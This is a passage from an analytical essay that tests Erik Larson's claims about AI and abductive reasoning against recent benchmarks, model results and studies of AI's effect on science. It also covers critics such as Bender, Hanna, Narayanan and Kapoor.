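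Larson told FARSIGHT that induction can't handle novelty, and these stories were chosen for being unusual. Gemini may be biased toward prose written by another language model, so the margin is somewhat suspect. That bias makes the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 harder to explain, since both are language models. Still, the explanations only have to be plausible. The man whose friends kept inviting him is fictional, so there is no true reason to discover, and a model can do well here without testing its guesses against the facts.

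### Beans and syllogisms

Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) adapted Peirce's bag example, replacing the beans with balls, in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*. They gave models a rule and an observation, for example that everything from the bag is white and that these balls are white. The models had to choose the best explanation: the balls came from the bag, they did not, or neither was a good explanation. A matching set of problems tested deduction, and each set had 216 problems.

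Without worked examples, GPT-4 got 72.2% of the deductions and 41.7% of the abductions right. With eight examples, its score rose to 95.8% on deduction but fell to 28.7% on abduction. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, had the highest abduction score with examples, 75.5%, still below its 84.7% on deduction. Abe and colleagues conclude that language models are worse at abduction than at deduction.

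The details cast doubt on that conclusion. "Neither" was the right answer to half of the abduction problems, and GPT-4 never chose it when given no examples. In one of these problems, the rule is that everything white was in the bag, and the balls are white. The balls must therefore have been in the bag. But being in the bag doesn't explain why they are white, so the study counts that answer as wrong. All 108 "neither" problems have an option like this, which must be true but doesn't explain the observation.

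GPT-4 chose that option in 103 of the 108 cases, so it was doing deduction when the researchers wanted an explanation. A person who understood the word "explains" should avoid this mistake. But failing to follow the question is different from being unable to form a hypothesis. When there was a good explanation, GPT-4 found it in 90 of 108 cases.

The study also tested older models than its date suggests: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, all released by early 2024. The researchers limited each answer to ten tokens, which left the models no room to work through the problem. They tested no people, so nobody knows how many would fall for the same option.

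Salimi's group found the same ordering when they pooled results from three earlier papers. The median scores were about 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. The exact numbers mean little because the pooled tests differ in difficulty. But if a system trained by induction could only do induction, as Larson's argument suggests, one would not expect induction to have the lowest score.

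### An explanation kept in memory

All of these tests give the model the relevant facts in the prompt. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, instead made GPT-4o rely on facts it had learned in training. They used three fictitious chatbots, two from an earlier study and one of their own. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, and checked that none of these contained an example of the behaviour.

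Then they showed the trained model a conversation in which it seemed to have replied in German, and asked its name. It said Pangolin at least 84% of the time. The conversation never mentioned Pangolin, so the model had to connect the German replies with a description it had read in training.

This worked for only one of the three chatbots, Pangolin, which started from a high baseline: the model already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time without any sample conversation. It rarely recognised Albatross, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's replies. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, couldn't do any of this.

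A second experiment produced better results with Axolotl. The researchers trained GPT-4o in rounds on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. A copy given Axolotl's description began half its words with vowels after four rounds, while a copy without it needed seven. For a while, the first copy also gave its name as Axolotl more often.

Imran and colleagues suspect that the ability grows with model size, but they tested only two models, too few to establish a trend, and neither was stronger than GPT-4o. The study shows that a model can sometimes retrieve an explanation that the question doesn't supply. Because the researchers had put that explanation in the model's training, the study can't show that a model could think of one missing from both the question and its training.

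### Puzzles with hidden rules

The ARC-AGI tests come closer to that. François Chollet, whom Larson quotes against the idea of an intelligence explosion, designed the first version in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and has to work out what changed and make the same change to a new grid. For example, red shapes might fall to the bottom edge while blue ones stay where they are.

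ARC gives the solver no list of answers to choose from. Even a five-by-five grid with ten colours has 10²⁵ possible arrangements, so random guessing will almost never work. Countless rules would fit the few examples, and the solver has to settle on the one the designer had in mind. This resembles Larson's description of abduction as picking a plausible guess from an effectively infinite background. Salimi's group also counts a small version of ARC among the tests that partly capture explanatory reasoning.

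By late 2024 OpenAI's o3 was doing well on the original test. Chollet predicted that it would probably score below 30% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, even with a great deal of computation, while a clever person would score over 95%. He added that general AI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. In May 2025 the best models scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, well under his 30% ceiling, although at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts.

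Sixteen months after that 3.0% score, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its new model had scored 95.0%. A sceptic who took the low score as proof that language models can't form new rules, and so as a forecast about the whole method, would have been badly wrong. Chollet had been careful to predict only that the test would be hard for o3.

The third version replaces the grids with small interactive games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released the games in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

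The Foundation also reported a second score for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%, obtained with a different harness (the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back). The Foundation uses a standard harness to compare models fairly, so 62.7% is the right score for comparing GPT-6 Astra with earlier models. The second harness let the model use features OpenAI had designed for managing what it keeps in view during a long session. The Next Web titled its article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). But the same model played under both harnesses. With help keeping records, it could evidently work out the rules of nearly all the games, so difficulty forming hypotheses was not the main thing holding it back.

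Larson's objection that games are "closed by rules", as The New Atlantis quotes him, applies well to chess and Go, where the programmer supplies the rules and the aim. It is weaker against ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover both. The objection still applies in part, because the rules are fixed and the player sees the result of every move at once, while someone wondering why a street is wet gets no such feedback. Developers can also write thousands of similar games to train on, since a computer can score them, and this may be how scores rose so quickly. The Foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is a general AI.

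### New mathematics

A model can't have read the answer to a research problem that nobody has solved, but it can be hard to be sure that a problem is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list online, replied that "open" there only meant that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search and found published solutions that he had missed.

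A year later, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not released. They include a result about where there are no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

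Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and it usually takes more than deduction, which Larson has always accepted that machines can do. A mathematician has to guess an intermediate result that nobody has stated, then show that it holds and that it leads to the conclusion. Salimi and colleagues call guessing such a missing link a form of creative abduction. If the proofs are new, the guesses in them are new too, and the model can't have copied them from its training text.

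OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to go through hundreds of papers. Outsiders also can't run the model to find out how many attempts each result took or how much help it had. A Lean proof doesn't show whether a theorem was worth proving, or whether it was already in an obscure paper, which was the trouble with the Erdős problems. But it does rule out the complaint that the model only produced something that sounds like mathematics.

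Mathematics also suits training unusually well, because a proof checker can score each attempt, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. The manuscripts are strong evidence that a trained system can come up with new ideas in fields where a computer can test them, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in history or medicine, where a computer can't.

### Experiments and research papers

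In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. Finding a new enzyme system would be a discovery in Larson's sense if Claude had thought of it. The New York Times asked how much of the discovery was Claude's in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

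If so, the important hypothesis may already have been in the question. Claude might still have contributed by connecting the group's findings with other data, but nobody can credit it with the discovery without knowing what it had been told. A fair test would record everything the model was given.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing that in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't public, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, had much the same result.

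This supports the view that present systems are better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research. But the sample is only two questions. Agents that succeeded on 75% of such questions would still fail both about 6% of the time, so the study can't rule out even a fairly high success rate. The authors may also have been hard to please, since they had spent months on their own answers. And both models are weaker than GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

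### Larson on language models since 2023

In his November 2021 talk, Larson said that without some capacity for inference it is impossible to get a joke, discover a new vaccine or solve a murder mystery. He complained that "nobody can talk to Alexa", Amazon's voice assistant. He said the attempt to build general AI was "doomed to failure" unless somebody made a fundamental innovation.

People now talk to chatbots for hours, and Larson acknowledges the change in *After AI*, but he has not changed his mind about where the technology leads. In July 2025 he published a newsletter post called "There's No Escalator to AGI", and wrote in its subtitle that more powerful systems reveal "their limits. Not their minds." Later that month he wrote about why language models "still don't know what you mean", and in August he called AI "still just automation".

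Larson's claim that general AI is not inevitable still stands, because a high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on the next. But in 2021 he also predicted that machines without a theory of abduction would keep failing at ordinary language, and he cited their failures as evidence. They have since stopped failing, though nobody has produced the theory he asked for. The most natural conclusion is that they didn't need it for ordinary language.

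Larson could say that the models get the right answers without doing what people do. That may be true, and it is why he complains in *After AI* that they have taught nobody anything about human intelligence. But that is a complaint about science, and *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* was also about what machines would be able to do. A claim that the models have "limits" is too vague to test. Someone who wants to know whether general AI is coming needs to know which tasks the models will fail at, however they work.

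Another of his posts from August 2025, a more specific one, is about hybrid systems that check what an AI says. The idea is close to the mix of language models and linked facts he was already working on in 2021. If his remaining objection is that somebody has to check the models' answers, he is claiming much less than he did in the book. The two rejected papers support that objection, and so does OpenAI's warning about the proofs that no computer has checked.

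## Whether belief in inevitable AI harms science

Larson's second thesis could be true even if machines pass every test he sets them. He argues that the belief in inevitable AI is "bad for science", as The New Atlantis quotes him, because it undermines "a healthy culture for innovation" that explores unknowns. He makes four complaints about this belief:

- It discourages new ideas about intelligence.
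- It leads scientists to favour large datasets over theory.
- It concentrates research in the firms that own the data.
- It lowers people's esteem for human invention.

To support any of these claims, Larson needs evidence that the harm has happened and that the belief caused it. There is a fair amount of evidence for some of the harms. The cause is much harder to establish, because researchers have measured how much scientists use AI and who employs them, but rarely what they believe about AI's future.

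### New ideas, and the firms that pay for them

In *Why Big Data Can Be the Enemy of New Ideas* (Mind Matters, 2021), Larson complained that there was "just nothing new coming out of AI science anymore". By then, researchers had spent about a decade on deep learning. Reasoning models were a new development three years later, but a 2020 study of AI preprints by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos gives him some support. They found that the variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than those from universities, tended to use methods that need a lot of data and computation, and were more influential.

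This doesn't show that belief in inevitable AI caused the switch to neural networks. They had begun to beat other methods at vision, speech and translation, which was reason enough to switch, even for a researcher who thought general AI was a fantasy.

Research has become concentrated in companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from about 20% in 2004. Larson blames the ownership of data. Computing power and salaries probably matter more, since much of the text used to train language models came from the public web. The concentration harms science when outsiders can't check a result, as with the 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model that OpenAI has not released.

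### Copernicus and the wrong curve

Larson uses Copernicus as an example of abduction, and also as his favourite example of the danger of relying on data. He says earlier astronomers had fitted all the data "to the wrong curve", and that AI would only have entrenched the mistake by optimising their earth-centred model.

In that model, a planet moves around a small circle whose centre moves around a larger one. Enough circles can fit almost any repeating path, so a program rewarded only for accuracy could go on adding them forever. Larson is right about such a program. But in the old model, every planet had one circle that turned once a year, in step with the sun, and Copernicus could explain all of these yearly circles by a single motion, the earth's. A program rewarded for simplicity as well as accuracy would have a reason to look for that explanation.

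Raban Iten, Tony Metger and colleagues built such a program in 2020. They gave a neural network simulated positions of the sun and Mars as seen from the earth, and trained it to predict later positions using only two stored numbers that changed at a steady rate. The numbers it learned to use represented the angles of the earth and Mars around the sun. The researchers knew the answer and chose a design that suited it, so the network didn't repeat Copernicus's achievement. But the result shows that a system trained on data doesn't have to keep the earth at the centre.

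The wish to do without theory is also older than the current enthusiasm for AI, and scientists can make that mistake without believing in general AI. The philosopher Mel Andrews connects a 2008 claim that big data could "speak for themselves" with a complaint that the biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin made in 1985. They were criticising colleagues who used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many measurements into a few.

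### AI in 41 million papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), looked for effects on science as a whole in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and its classifications agreed well with those of experts who checked a sample. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

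Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for the others. The advantages in papers and citations remained in comparisons of scientists with similar early careers.

To measure the range of topics, Hao's group used software that turns each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with similar papers close together. They took samples of papers and calculated:

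knowledge extent = the largest distance from any paper p to the centre c

Here c is the average position of all the papers in the sample. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with each other. The group calls this "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular problem without building on each other's work. AI use was most common on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity and funding made little difference.

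This is the best evidence for Larson's second complaint. Hao and colleagues worry that scientists will neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce. James Evans, one of those colleagues, has also warned of "methodological monocultures", according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

But the 4.63% is hard to interpret. The paper's summary presents it as a loss in the volume of topics studied, but the formula measures a distance, which depends on the single most unusual paper in each sample. A second measure, of how evenly papers are spread over topics, points the same way, so the difference is probably real. But the difference is between AI papers and other papers, and AI papers are less than 1% of the total. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad one doesn't make science narrower unless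 their authors would otherwise have studied something else.

Hao's group acknowledges that it can't fully establish cause and effect. It also counted as AI principal component analysis and other techniques that chemists and geologists used long before anyone told them thinking machines were coming. The study therefore measures the use of AI, not belief that AI is inevitable.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reported more favourable results. Papers using AI tended to be more influential and more novel, both in how they combined existing ideas and in what they studied. The effect depended on how scientists used AI, and those who adapted it to their field did especially well on novelty of subject and on citations. Both studies could be right, since papers might each do something new in their own field and still use the same few datasets.

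### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes from amino acid sequences, often about as accurately as an experiment. By 2022 DeepMind had released more than 200 million predictions, while biologists had determined fewer than 200,000 structures in five decades.

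AlphaFold needed both data and theory. It learned from protein structures that biologists had deposited in a public databank, and it compared related proteins from many species, using an idea biologists already had. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other that preserves the fit, so paired changes suggest which parts of the chain are close together. AlphaFold still doesn't explain how a chain folds, and Larson could call its results prediction without understanding.

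Such predictions do not seem to have discouraged biologists who use AlphaFold from doing experiments. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures, which also tended to differ more from known ones. One plausible reason is that a predicted shape helps to fill in information that X-ray experiments miss. When X-rays scatter off a protein crystal, detectors record how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up. Laboratories that took up AlphaFold may have been unusually productive anyway, so AlphaFold may explain only part of the increase.

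AlphaFold also shows how commercial success can pay for basic research. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about half a billion dollars. In 2019, while working towards AlphaFold 2, DeepMind lost £477 million, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Few universities could have absorbed such losses. The hope of general AI had attracted money that would probably never have gone to biologists. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. But AlphaFold could not have worked without the public databank, and few other sciences have anything like it.

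### Esteem for human invention

Larson likes to quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that a society is unlikely to have much human intelligence if it doesn't invest in it. A *Wall Street Journal* review, quoted by Boffins Books, calls the danger "learned passivity", in which people assume that AI will solve their problems and so stop cultivating their own ingenuity. Larson had already objected to "swarm science" in the Human Brain Project.

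The nearest thing to evidence is Hao and colleagues' finding that the average AI team had 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams. If laboratories train fewer beginners, science may have fewer inventive people later. But Evans also co-wrote a 2019 study which found that small teams tend to produce more disruptive work than large ones. The junior scientists who used AI were more likely to lead projects later, though the statistical evidence for that is weak. None of this measures esteem, so this complaint has the least support of the four.

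### Two other attacks on overselling

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attack the industry more broadly. They treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for ordinary automation and describe language models as "synthetic text extrusion machines". Their main concerns are workers, energy use and the power of technology companies. In their view, hype helps companies take people's writing and art as training data and replace human services with cheaper substitutes. They propose "strategic refusal", which means declining to use AI where the evidence or one's values count against it.

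Larson reviewed Bender and Hanna's book for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* in October 2025. He shares their dislike of the idea that AI is inevitable, but he treats general AI as a real scientific problem that nobody knows how to solve, whereas they reject describing machines as intelligent at all. He also wants better AI systems. A theory of abduction would answer his main objection to present AI, but it would not improve the working conditions that Bender and Hanna describe.

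Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with Larson in another way. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything, but slowly. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power, because owners had to replace machines driven by a central shaft with machines that had their own motors, and then rearrange the building. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their argument doesn't depend on AI lacking a kind of reasoning, as Larson's does, so better test scores weaken it much less.

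Kapoor and Narayanan have found a more direct harm to science than any in Larson's book. In 2023 they listed 294 papers in 17 fields with "data leakage", in which information about the test answers gets into a program's training. For example, a researcher might fill in missing values with averages taken from the whole dataset, including the part reserved for testing. The program then looks more accurate than it is. In studies that predicted civil wars, complex machine-learning models had seemed to beat older statistical methods, but their advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. Overconfidence in AI is a likely reason reviewers missed such mistakes, though carelessness with statistics is common without it.

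The neuroscientist Tim Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, accuses companies and funders of treating AI as a "magic accelerant" for science. Borrowing an analogy from Narayanan and Kapoor, he compares this to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. If science is slow because it rewards safe projects, faster tools will produce more of them.

### The cost of underselling

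Critics can mislead people too. In *"The AI Con" Con*, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog says that Bender and Hanna's picture of what AI can do would have been accurate in 2020 but is now outdated. LLRX's *Book Review* (2025) credits them with identifying real problems, such as energy use and the loss of in-person mentoring, but finds the book not objective enough. Dembski, who sides with Larson, made a similar mistake with his outdated claim about Winograd schemas.

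Underselling AI can also weaken the critics' own case. An employer can replace far more people with a machine that works than with one that doesn't, so anyone worried about jobs has a strong reason to be accurate about what it can do.

Governments face a similar problem. Suppose that preparing for some dangerous capability costs C, that being unprepared for it would cost L, and that preparation would prevent the whole loss. If the capability has a probability p of arriving, preparing is worthwhile when:

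p × L > C

If L is ten times C, a government should prepare whenever p is above 10%. Ministers would leave the country exposed if a critic persuaded them that a real 20% chance was only 5%, and would waste public money if a company persuaded them of the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this uncertainty by favouring measures that help whichever forecast is right, such as making institutions better at withstanding attacks and mistakes.

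### Larson's alternative

Larson sets out his own proposal in *Augmented Human Intelligence*, an MIT Press book he wrote with Chee-We Ng, an investor and entrepreneur. According to Penguin Random House, they argue that developers should stop aiming for autonomous superintelligent agents and build systems that extend human judgment, understanding and decision-making. The German bookseller lesen.de gives the publication date as 27 October 2026, but Massive Bookshop, in what seems to be the more recent listing, gives 11 May 2027. MIT Press may have postponed the book, and there is no confirmation that it has been published.

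The idea dates back at least to 1962, when Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, set out a programme for "augmenting human intellect". But adding a person doesn't always improve the result. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI, and the two working together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. The combination also did worse at making decisions than at creating things. Larson and Ng want to improve decisions, so they will need to design systems that help people recognise when to trust the machine and when to overrule it.
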